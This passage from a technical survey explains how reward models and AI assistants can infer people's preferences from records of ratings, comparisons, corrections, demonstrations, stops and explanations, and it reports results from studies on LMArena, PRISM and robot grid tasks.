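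Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. The descriptions are still rough, and they advise reading examples before relying on the descriptions.

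Up to this point, the method has not looked at the choices. The last step estimates how each feature predicts them:

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

Here, *z* is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps the method from crediting a feature with an advantage that comes from longer answers. If β is positive, answers with the feature tend to win.

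Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results. Each number is the percentage-point change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when the answer has the feature and its length stays the same.

| Dataset | Source of the choices | Some features that predict them |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | visitors' votes on answers to their own prompts | refusing the request, −31; headings, lists and bold type, +19 |
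| Community Alignment | choices among four answers written to differ in values | prose instead of lists, −48; sustainability, −34 |
| HH-RLHF | choices of the more helpful or less harmful answer | going along with violent or illegal requests, −14; uncertainty or deflection, −14 |
| PRISM | ratings of answers, often on contested topics | declining to give an opinion, −14; asserting definite opinions, −8 |
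| Reddit | upvotes on comments | a definite answer, +8; informal language, +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | comparisons for safety training | fulfilling a harmful request, −34 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | comparisons for training the Tulu 3 models | coherent, fluent language, +43; a short, minimal answer, −34 |

These few features capture most of what a much larger model can predict. Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model that reads the full text, scoring both by AUC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Averaged over five of the datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93 per cent on LMArena but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, where choices seem to depend on things that a short list of features misses. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable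 descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in embeddings.

Some people in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the active features of each pair and judged that at least one feature matched in 60 per cent of cases. With four randomly chosen inactive features, the rate was 33 per cent. The test ignored direction, so if someone praised an answer for discussing AI, the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match. The result therefore shows that the method often finds the right topic, but not that it finds the person's reason.

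### Refusals on LMArena

The strongest preference in the LMArena data was against refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was largest and found that one model had typically refused a toxic request while the other had complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied.

To test how these votes affect a model, they trained a reward model on the original LMArena data, and again after swapping the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. The swap raised accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test, from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Performance on the other parts of the test did not measurably change.

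This is strong evidence about the reward model, because the researchers changed the labels and saw its behaviour change. It's much weaker evidence about the voters' reasons. They may have wanted the toxic content, found the refusals preachy, or voted for the only answer that did what they asked. The researchers didn't need to know which, because the relabelling replaced the voters' judgement with the developers' own view of what a safe model should do.

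### From a list of principles to a decision

Clifford and colleagues examine two obvious measures of how good a principle is. *Coverage* is the share of pairs to which the principle applies, and *accuracy* is the share of those pairs on which it picks the right answer.

A principle that applies to only a few pairs can have high accuracy by luck. In one run of the original method on 520 AlpacaEval pairs, the selected principles had an average accuracy of 88 per cent, but half of them applied to about two pairs or fewer. On new pairs, the average accuracy dropped to 59 per cent. Findeis and colleagues' 10 per cent cut-off protects against this, but it can also remove an important reason that rarely applies. For example, if only one message in 50 contains a client's data, the cut-off would discard a rule about handling that data, even if it was the overseer's most important rule.

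Good scores for individual principles don't guarantee a good list. "Give more detail" and "include specific examples" may both score well, but the second adds little once the first is on the list. Clifford and colleagues' refined method, ICAI+, produced principles with better coverage and accuracy. Yet a language model following them matched only 65.5 per cent of people's choices, compared with 64.5 per cent before the refinement.

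The list also doesn't settle which draft to choose when principles conflict. Suppose the analyst finds that the overseer preferred shorter drafts, politer drafts and drafts without client data. One new draft is short and polite but names a client, and the other is long and blunt but names nobody. A majority vote among the three principles picks the first draft. A *priority vote*, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks the second if the client-data principle is the most accurate. Conflicts like this help explain why Clifford and colleagues found only 73 per cent agreement between a language model and a majority vote.

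The language model was more accurate than the majority vote on new pairs, with 64.5 per cent against 60.7. Clifford and colleagues suggest that this is because the model fills gaps in the list of principles with its own preferences, not because it weighs the principles more as people do. If so, some of its accuracy would not come from the principles. With the refined principles, the majority vote came within a percentage point of the language model, which supports this explanation. An analyst who wants to know the overseer's reasons may do better with a simple voting rule, because its mistakes show where the list is incomplete.

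Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both found that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72 per cent of the time. When one model applied the same principle repeatedly, its results matched about 80 per cent of the time, so noise explains only some of the disagreement between models.

Different models can find different principles in the same record. Clifford and colleagues ran the original method on PRISM with two models. The constitution from DeepSeek v3.1 favoured answers that express understanding of the user's concern and attend to relationships, while the one from GPT-4o mini favoured answers that invite elaboration and give practical advice on cash flow. They matched people's choices on new pairs 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of the time, respectively. Clifford and colleagues picked this example because the scores were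 so close, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. But it does show that we can't tell from predictive success which list, if either, contains the reasons people had.

### Why a predictive principle may not be the reason

Findeis and colleagues found that the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57 per cent of choices in both the PRISM and LMArena data. Hardly anyone would say they liked an answer because it was too long, but length may be a sign of something they do value.

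In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for the reasons behind ratings in PRISM, a dataset whose 1,396 participants rated answers and also how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness. Length was not one of the seven, but it predicted ratings better than any of the other text features in the study, which measured 12 in all. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. A participant may therefore have approved of a long answer because it seemed informative, while the text analysis detected only its length.

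The stated priorities fit this account. People who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it, but they didn't, on average, give more weight to the text feature designed to measure it. Length itself probably does matter to some people, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight. These results are all correlations, so they make the account plausible but don't prove it.

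A feature can also predict disapproval because it tends to appear where it is irrelevant. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability took 34 percentage points off an answer's chance of winning. Three quarters of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues found pairs in which an answer brought up sustainability in response to an unrelated request. For example, someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was advised to rent or buy second-hand. Participants probably objected because the advice was off topic, though the size of the effect differed between political groups, so attitudes to sustainability may have played some part. A reward model that learns to mark down any mention of sustainability would misjudge an answer to someone who had asked about it.

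Sometimes the pattern reflects who did the judging. On LMArena, the people who write the prompts also vote on the answers. Those who make toxic requests are presumably more willing than others to accept toxic answers, and they cast most of the votes on refusals of such requests. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as *confounding*, where something about a person influences both what she sees and what she chooses. The preference against refusals may therefore belong to a self-selected group of voters and not to LMArena's users in general.

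Testing a principle on new pairs may not show that it is wrong, because new pairs from the same source usually share the old pairs' correlations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated this with a simulated judge that gave three quarters of the weight to following instructions and one quarter to truthfulness. They trained reward models on datasets that varied in how closely the two qualities were correlated. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind barely fell, from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent, but accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. The original data had a correlation of 0.63, so the problem isn't confined to extreme cases.

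A reason inferred from a record of approvals can do harm even if it is false. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a study of what predicts preferences between research answers, does not claim that its features cause people's choices, but warns that AI judges can learn to rely on them anyway. If a harmful principle fits the data well, a model may adopt it even if no person held it.

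### Evidence that a principle is the reason

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar interpret a correlation as a cause only if, among other conditions, no hidden factor influences both the pairs people see and the choices they make, and the relevant features occur in every combination. The second condition rules out confounded features such as P, E and L.

If two features usually occur together, an existing record may still show which one people responded to, provided it includes some cases where only one is present. LMArena voters disliked refusals and also disliked answers that avoided sexual content, and the second preference could have been a by-product of the first. When Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either answer refused outright, about 9 per cent of the data, the preference for sexual content remained as strong as before, so a dislike of outright refusals can't be the whole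 explanation.

New experiments can test a model fitted to existing choices. One way is to use *minimal pairs*, in which two items differ in one feature and are as alike as possible in everything else. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) did this with a model fitted to ordinary choices. In one task, language models chose between numbers, and larger numbers also tended to have a higher sum of digits. The fitted model predicted the results of the minimal pairs well, with correlations of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. This is encouraging for regression methods, but people comparing long answers may be harder to predict than language models choosing between very simple items.

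Even a minimal pair can leave the reason unclear. If people prefer the longer of two otherwise similar answers, they may like length or think the longer answer tells them more. To tell which, an analyst could pad an answer with sentences that add no information. If people no longer prefer the longer version, they valued length only as a sign of information. If they still prefer it, the analyst would have to find out whether they knew it was padded, since they may have mistaken length for information.

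If an overseer has left, an analyst can instead show new pairs to people with the same job and instructions, but their answers are evidence about her only to the extent that they judge as she did.

### Working through a record

For someone who has only a record, the order of the work matters, because early checks can save a lot of misplaced analysis.

1. Find out who chose the cases, who judged them and what instructions they had. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, people chose the less harmful answer, while LMArena voters wrote their own prompts and chose freely. The same feature can mean different things in the two records.
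2. Before looking at the choices, list the features that vary within pairs and count how often they come apart. Strike from the possible findings any feature that never varies, and treat features that always move together as one.
3. Set some pairs aside for testing, and search the rest with both methods. When Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on five datasets, 43 of their own 50 predicted choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. But 21 of the latter still added information when they combined the two lists. Theirs tended to be specific and the others general.
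4. Repeat the search with another language model, and be wary of principles that only one of them finds.
5. Choose an explicit rule for combining the principles, and test the whole procedure on the pairs set aside. A reward model trained on the same data gives an idea of how much the principles miss.
6. Read the pairs that each principle explains best, and also those it gets wrong. This is how Movva and colleagues discovered that the sustainability advice was off topic.
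7. Write down the explanations that still fit and find cases on which they disagree. The same cases can later serve to test an agent trained on the record.

The analyst would not get past the second step with the assistant's original record. He should report P, E and L as a single feature and look for new evidence before letting the assistant send the two-line note to the accountant.

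## Choosing between ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations

If the overseer still works at the firm, a developer can ask her for new feedback instead of relying only on old verdicts to work out her rule. The developer has to choose whether to ask her to rate messages, compare two drafts, correct a bad one or write one herself. These options take different amounts of her time and rule out different explanations for her verdicts.

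### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon and colleagues call their general model, which treats all feedback as a choice from a set of options, *reward-rational choice*. A *grounding function* ψ translates each option into behaviour, because a reward function can score a robot's movement but not the press of a button. With ψ included, the exponential formula from the first section becomes

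P(*c* | *r*, C) ∝ exp(β·*r*(ψ(*c*))).

To add a new kind of feedback, a developer specifies the options and what each one stands for.

| Feedback | Her options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | press the button or leave it alone | pressing: the movement so far, then standing still; not pressing: the whole planned movement |
| Comparison | the two movements she sees | that movement |
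| Correction | every push she could give the robot's arm | the planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the point she pushed it to |
| Demonstration | every movement she could have made | that movement |

If the overseer never makes mistakes, the behaviour she chose has at least as much reward as the behaviour each other option represents. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal and may cross a rug on the way. If she prefers a route around the rug to one across it, the robot learns that crossing the rug is bad. It learns nothing about the goal, because both routes end there. A demonstration also shows that the goal is worth reaching, since she could have gone somewhere else. In general, feedback can't reveal her attitude to anything that all the options have in common.

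Unless the feedback is a comparison, the agent has to guess which options the person giving it thought she had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead the agent to infer the wrong reward function.

### What each kind reveals about the message rule

The overseer's verdict on a message with all three features provides no information. But suppose she corrects the message by removing the client's data. Removing any one feature in her rule makes the message acceptable, and we can assume that she picks among those features at random. Rules E, L and EL are now impossible, because removing P would not have fixed the message under any of them. Four rules remain:

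- P, with probability 3/7
- PE and PL, with probability 3/14 each
- PEL, with probability 1/7

Rule P is the most probable because, under that rule, removing P was the only way to fix the message. The correction reduces the assistant's uncertainty by 0.93 bits, from 2.81 to 1.88. Of this reduction, 0.81 bits come from learning that the corrected message is acceptable, which her verdict on that message would also have shown. The other 0.12 bits come from her decision to remove P rather than something else.

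A verdict on the short note that takes client data out of the firm provides slightly more information, 0.99 bits on average, but somebody has to think of that note first. With a correction, the overseer herself turns an uninformative message into a separating case, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which features are confounded.

After the correction, the assistant correctly forecasts, with a probability of 9/14, that she would reject the short note. It also wrongly forecasts that she would reject a long internal memo with client data. The correction therefore prevents a leak but causes an unnecessary refusal, which is a better outcome at the stakes used earlier.

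All this depends on which options the assistant assumes she had. Suppose she removes the client's data and also trims the message to a page, but only because she already has it open. An assistant that treats every change as reflecting one of her reasons would keep only PL and PEL and discard her actual rule.

Next, suppose she herself writes a long message to a colleague that contains private data. She would not have sent it under rules P, L or PL, so E, PE, EL and PEL remain. The assistant learns 0.81 bits, the same as if it had written the message and she had approved. But many of the messages she might write, such as a short internal note with no private data, are acceptable under every rule and so rule nothing out. If she picks at random from all the kinds of message she would approve of, a demonstration provides only 0.40 bits on average.

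For a comparison, the agent could show her the short outside note with client data and the long internal memo with client data. Under rules E and PE she prefers the memo, and under L and PL she prefers the note. Under P both are bad, and under EL and PEL both are fine. If she has to pick one, her answer in those three cases is a coin toss, so the comparison provides 1 − 3/7 = 0.57 bits of information. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recommends choosing comparisons by this quantity, which is the agent's uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew what she wanted. The agent then avoids pairs that she can't tell apart, such as two identical drafts, which would provide no information.

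The timing of an emergency stop can be informative. Suppose she watches the assistant compose a message and stops it as soon as the draft breaks her rule. The assistant first inserts the client's data, then adds an outside address, then writes more than a page. If she stops it at the first step, her rule is P. If she stops it at the second, her rule is E or PE, and at the third, it is one of the four rules that include L.

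| What the overseer does | Average information, in bits |
|---|---|
| Judges a message with all three features | 0 |
| Writes a message, picked at random from the kinds she approves of | 0.40 |
| Picks the better of the note and the memo, with no ties allowed | 0.57 |
| Corrects a message with all three features | 0.93 |
| Judges the short outside note with client data | 0.99 |
| Stops the assistant as soon as the draft breaks her rule | 1.38 |
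| Picks the better of the note and the memo, or says they are equal | 1.56 |
| Judges the note and the memo separately | 1.95 |

Two separate verdicts give more information than a comparison of the same two drafts because her rule has only two grades, acceptable and unacceptable. If quality came in degrees, she would give the same "yes" or "no" to many drafts that she could easily rank.

### A few questions or unlimited questions

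Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared kinds of feedback for rewards that do come in degrees. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let Φ(ξ) be the discounted total of each feature over a stretch of behaviour ξ, and *w* the weights. Every piece of flawless feedback then supplies one or more inequalities of the form

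*w* · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0,

where ξ⁺ is the behaviour that the overseer favoured and ξ⁻ an alternative. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the *feasible region*, and the smaller it is, the more the agent knows. (A weighted sum of P, E and L can't express rule PE. The developer would have to add "private data leaving the firm" as a feature of its own, so the size of the region measures doubt about the weights and not about how the features combine.)

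On a small grid with two kinds of cell, Larian and colleagues gave the agent five randomly chosen pieces of feedback of a single kind. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. This is because a comparison, correction or stop supplies only one inequality, while a demonstration supplies many, since the demonstrator's action at every step has to be at least as good as each action she passed up.

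They then varied the number of queries from 1 to 20, with 100 random samples for each setting. A single demonstration cut the region to a small fraction of its size. Comparisons left a much larger region at first, but nearly matched demonstrations by 15 to 20 queries. With corrections and stops, the region soon stopped shrinking.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons instead leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Demonstrations rank lower than before because they show only that the best behaviour beats the alternatives from the same starting point. With enough comparisons, the overseer can rank every pair, including pairs of bad options and pairs with different starting points. Corrections compare only behaviours that start in the same situation, and a stop compares a movement only with a shortened version of itself.

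Larian and colleagues prove that the feasible region for unlimited comparisons always lies inside the region for each of the other kinds of feedback. They also prove that it is strictly smaller, but for this they assume that at least one comparison adds something the other kind doesn't already imply. This assumption is close to the conclusion, so the useful part of the result is the account of what each kind leaves out. Comparisons never overtook demonstrations within the 20 queries tested, so a developer who can ask only 20 questions should not count on them doing so.

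One compromise is to start with demonstrations and finish with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight grids, four for learning and four for testing, and 50 different reward functions. In each of ten rounds, the agent asked for whichever kind of feedback it expected to rule out more candidate reward functions. It learned more from demonstrations early on and more from comparisons later. The mixture led to better behaviour than demonstrations alone and needed fewer rounds than comparisons alone. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) includes a proof that this order provides at least as much information as any other if the agent chooses its comparisons by information gain. The order is a less safe choice when the overseer is bad at demonstrating.

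### Why one environment may not be enough

Some doubts remain however much feedback the agent gets, because the choices that would resolve them never arise in its environment. Suppose an overseer's weights for P, E and L are (−3, 0, 0), so she minds only private data. In her department, every message has all three features or none. A message with all three scores −3 and a message with none scores 0. The weights (−1, −1, −1) produce the same scores, so no feedback from this department could distinguish the two sets of weights. In another department, where messages differ only in length, an overseer with the first set would be indifferent and one with the second would prefer short messages.

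Larian and colleagues prove this in general. Each environment allows certain differences in features between courses of action. If a second environment allows a difference that no combination of the first environment's differences can produce, some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback from the first environment and fails in the second. The proof takes a vector at right angles to every difference in the first environment and adds it to the true weights. This changes all the scores there by the same amount, so every preference stays the same.

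An experiment with 200 generated layouts of a six-cell grid tested how common the problem is. The agent had every optimal demonstration in each layout, but these narrowed the weights to a narrow range in some layouts and left a wide range in others. In one pair of grids, feedback in the first could teach everything that feedback in the second could, and more, so teaching in the first was enough for both.

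Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching or HSCOT, uses this fact to plan a lesson:

1. List every distinct inequality that any piece of feedback could supply in any of the training environments.
2. Pick the environment that offers the most inequalities not yet on offer, and repeat until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
3. Within those environments, pick individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

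Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 simple grids and on 50 grids with lava, where the agent should reach a goal without touching or skirting the lava. They held back ten of each for testing and ran everything ten times. They compared HSCOT with a teacher who gave the same number of pieces of feedback, spread at random over the environments. With HSCOT, *regret* on the held-back grids, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible behaviour, was zero in the simple grids and close to zero in the lava grids for every kind of feedback. Random teaching left more regret in every case. HSCOT also covered every inequality on the list, while random teaching covered only a small fraction.

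HSCOT needed fewer environments too. These are averages over the two kinds of grid:

| Feedback | Environments used by HSCOT | Environments used by random teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Comparisons | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Emergency stops | 8.9 | 11.0 |

Stops were the weakest kind of feedback even with careful selection. In an example that covered all 50 lava grids, stops left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three kinds left none. With random selection, though, stops did better than comparisons in the lava grids. People stop a robot when it is about to enter lava, and avoiding lava is what matters most in these grids. Two randomly chosen routes rarely differ in whether they touch lava. How a developer picks the cases can therefore matter more than the kind of feedback.

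HSCOT requires a teacher who knows the true weights and never makes a mistake. The results show how much a well-planned lesson can achieve, but an agent that doesn't know the weights can't plan its own questions this way. A developer can still do some of the planning without knowing the weights. Before collecting any feedback, they can check which feature differences each department's messages allow, then choose departments that cover differences the others miss.

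### Learning from several kinds of feedback

Most uses of reward learning are much more complex than grids with a handful of features. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of feedback in ten larger environments: three driving tasks, one robot arm and six simulated bodies that have to run, hop or swim. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description here is a score for a cluster of similar situations and actions, not an explanation in words.

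They produced all the feedback by computer. For each environment, they cut recorded behaviour into 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. They calculated ratings and comparisons from the true reward, and took demonstrations and corrections from well-trained agents. They then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, used each reward model to train a new agent, and repeated this with five separate datasets.

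Descriptions generally gave the best results of any kind of feedback, though demonstrations were best in the swimmer environment. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, which counts against the common assumption that comparisons are the natural choice.

In the environments with simulated bodies, reward models trained on ratings, comparisons or descriptions correlated highly with the true reward, while those trained on corrections or demonstrations matched it less closely. The test favoured ratings, however, because the researchers made them by dividing the true scores into ten equal bands. Real people don't see the true scores, and may use a ten-point scale differently from one day to the next. When Metz and colleagues added errors, the correlation fell more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. Ratings also became noticeably less useful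 when there were few of them, while comparisons remained relatively useful. The way the researchers reduced the data may have put ratings at a disadvantage, though.

Reward models that correlated highly with the true reward did not reliably lead to good behaviour. With a four-legged body, agents performed poorly even though their reward models matched the true reward closely. With a humanoid body, agents came close to expert performance using reward models that matched the true reward poorly, especially those trained on demonstrations. This is reassuring about demonstrations for a developer who only wants good behaviour, but it also means that an agent's good behaviour is weak evidence that it has learned what the overseer values.

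Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all six reward models. The average did as well as the best single kind of feedback in one running task, but no better than a typical single kind in a walking task. Averaging is difficult partly because separately trained models use different scales. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by fitting one reward function to all the feedback at once, with a separate feedback model for each kind.

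Maps of what the agent learned on a ten-by-ten grid show how the kinds of feedback complement each other. After two demonstrations, its reward estimates were confident along the demonstrated paths and uncertain elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led it to overvalue places it often passed through. Ratings taught it where the goal was but little about the surroundings, and stops taught it what to avoid but not where to go.

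The table shows how well agents trained on each reward function performed. A score of 0 is the performance of random behaviour, and 100 is that of an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | All three plus stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with few rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 95.3 |
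| Swinging up a double pendulum | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 93.5 |

Ratings alone were enough for the pendulum and the pole but worked poorly for the cliff. The amount of feedback differed by kind. On the grids, the agent got 64 comparisons or 64 ratings but only one demonstration. The last column also benefits from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues kept the total fixed, mixtures still matched or beat the best single kind in the three control tasks, but on the grids a single informative kind was often better. All of this feedback was simulated too.

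### How reliable the overseer is

Developers often set β, the overseer's reliability in the formula, to 1 for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that this can do a lot of harm, and that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it.

Suppose one draft is better than another by 1 point and the overseer picks the worse one by mistake. If the agent assumes β = 1, the probability of this under her true reward function is 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, so the agent treats it as an ordinary slip. If the agent assumes β = 5, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.007, and a single slip nearly rules out the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Underestimating β is less dangerous. If she never makes mistakes, the true reward function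 remains among those that fit her choices best whatever β the agent assumes, and a low β only makes the agent less certain.

Reliability also affects which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulations, demonstrations provided more information than comparisons when the overseer was reliable and less when she was unreliable, even with the same β for both kinds of feedback. An unreliable demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of options, most of which reveal little about her reward function. The random messages that provided only 0.40 bits had the same weakness. In a comparison, the agent can limit the overseer to two options whose difference matters. So the advice to begin with demonstrations assumes that the overseer is good at giving them.

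Ghosal and colleagues propose a calibration phase, in which a person gives feedback for a goal the researchers have told her, so that they can estimate her β from her mistakes. They tried this with seven people on a grid where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. Estimating β separately for each kind of feedback made learning from demonstrations more accurate, and helped most when the agent could choose which kind to request. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. In simulations, estimating β also helped when people were shortsighted but not when they were over-optimistic, so a single number can't represent every kind of bias.

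A firm could do the same with messages. The developer would tell the overseer to apply a made-up rule, such as "reject anything with an attachment", and count how often she breaks it in her verdicts, corrections and drafts.

Using several kinds of feedback partly protects an agent from wrong assumptions about any one of them. Baur and colleagues tested this by giving an agent wrong assumptions about one kind at a time. When it learned from all four kinds, it kept at least 90 per cent of its performance after errors in the model of comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38 to 50 per cent after errors in the model of demonstrations. When it learned from demonstrations alone, such errors cut one score from 95.0 to 9.9.

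### What the feedback costs

An overseer's time is usually scarcer than computing power. If a verdict takes her ten seconds and a correction two minutes, a verdict on the short outside note provides about 13 times as much information per minute as a correction. But if she was going to fix the message anyway, the correction takes her no extra time.

Physical effort also matters when people teach robots. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared 12 people who answered comparison questions with 12 people from an earlier study who moved a robot's arm by hand to demonstrate a task. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. The researchers found no sign that comparisons took more mental effort, though a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. Some participants liked knowing which feature the robot was unsure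 about, while others felt that focusing on one feature kept them from balancing it against the rest.

Each question also interrupts the overseer. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks a question only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold representing the burden of asking. The threshold is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. In the messages example, uncertainty starts at its maximum of log 7. If the overseer prefers the memo to the note, only E and PE remain, and uncertainty drops to log 2, or 36 per cent of the maximum. The assistant would then wait until the threshold fell below that level before asking again. But the threshold doesn't account for the stakes. The difference between E and PE decides whether the assistant can write to outsiders at all, so it might well be worth asking sooner.

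A developer can weigh the information feedback provides against the effort it takes when deciding what kind to request, as well as when to request it. One of the robots in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) compares the value of asking a person what she prefers with that of asking her to demonstrate a skill, relative to the effort each takes. People may also like to choose the kind of feedback themselves. In an in-person study, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) found that participants considered a robot that accepts demonstrations, corrections and preferences a better learner than the robots it was compared with, although differences in learning time may have influenced their judgment.

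When the overseer can choose which kind of feedback to give, her choice is itself evidence of what she wants. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could correct a robot or switch it off near some lava. If every possible correction led through the lava, she switched the robot off, and a robot that considered her alternatives became more certain that lava was bad. If she corrected the robot when she could have switched it off, the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered to her. This reasoning misleads the robot if she chooses less carefully, for instance by always using the nearest button. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption of careful choice for such people.

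### Matching the feedback to the task

Unlike an explanation, none of these kinds of feedback identifies the feature the overseer objects to. The best choice depends on how her standard works, how many questions she will answer and how well she can do the task herself.

| Feedback | What it reveals | What the agent has to assume | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | whether one case is acceptable | that her standard stays the same from case to case | she draws a clear line, and the developer can construct separating cases |
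| Rating | roughly how good a case is, even among bad ones | that she uses the scale consistently | quality comes in degrees, and she can rate many cases cheaply |
| Comparison | which of two cases is better, even if both are bad | how reliable she is, and that she has a preference | she can answer many questions, or is bad at demonstrating |
| Emergency stop | when the behaviour became unacceptable | that she is watching and reacts promptly | mistakes are dangerous, and other feedback shows what to do instead |
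| Correction | a change that makes the behaviour better or acceptable | which other changes she considered, and that she made no unnecessary ones | nobody knows which features are confounded, or she fixes the work anyway |
| Demonstration | a good way to do the task and, over many steps, which actions she passed up | how skilled she is, and what else she could have done | the task has many steps, she does it well and time allows only a few queries |

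## Asking the overseer for her reasons

The overseer can also tell the assistant why she objects. Suppose she rejects another long client report addressed to an outsider, and the assistant asks for her reason. If she answers, "I mind client data leaving the firm, and nothing else", only rule PE remains. All seven rules predicted her verdict, so the assistant learned nothing from the verdict, and her explanation supplies all 2.81 bits it needed to identify her rule.

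People rarely explain themselves so completely. The overseer is more likely to say "it contains client data", which is true but leaves four possible rules, P, PE, PL and PEL. If she picks a feature of her rule at random to mention, the assistant learns 0.93 bits, the same as it would from seeing her remove the client's data. But she only has to say a few words instead of making an edit.

An assistant that mistakes the partial explanation for a complete one would settle on rule P and refuse to pass client data between colleagues, even though she allows this. It can avoid the error by asking two follow-up questions. The first is whether she would have accepted the report if it had stayed inside the firm. She says yes, which leaves PE and PEL. The second is whether she would have accepted a one-page version. She says no, so length isn't part of her rule. Both questions describe separating cases,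 so the assistant doesn't have to wait for such messages to come up.

### Naming the difference between two cases

*Discriminative feature feedback* is a formal model of learning from partial explanations. Each round has three steps:

1. A new case arrives.
2. The learner predicts its label and cites an earlier case with that label as its justification.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher says nothing. If it is wrong, she gives the correct label and names a feature that is true of the new case but not of the cited one.

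*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives the example of a learner that calls an animal a zebra and cites a picture of a zebra. The teacher replies that the animal is a horse because, unlike the one in the picture, it has no stripes.

Suppose the teacher's labels follow R rules, each a combination of at most M features, and all other cases get a default label. The best possible learner then makes at most R × M mistakes, even if the cases arrive in the worst possible order, and however many other features they have. The overseer of the messages has one rule with two features, so this learner would make at most two mistakes in predicting her labels.

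Suppose the overseer only names differences that matter to her. The assistant starts by predicting that she will reject every message, and cites one of the rejected client reports. The next message is an internal note with client data. She approves it and explains that, unlike the report, it stays inside the firm. The assistant now knows that E (the message goes outside the firm) is in her rule, and predicts rejection only for outside messages. She then approves a newsletter for outsiders because it contains no client data, so the assistant learns that P (the message contains client data) is in her rule as well. From then on, its predictions are always right. Both of its mistakes were needless refusals, which do far less harm than a leak, although she has to look at messages that the assistant wanted to hold back.

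Without explanations, the limit on mistakes grows with the number of features. Suppose only one feature in a million matters and the learner gets only labels. Each mistake may rule out no more than half of the remaining features, so an adversary who picks the cases can make the learner wrong 19 times before it finds the one that matters. If the learner also gets explanations, one mistake is enough for it to find that feature.

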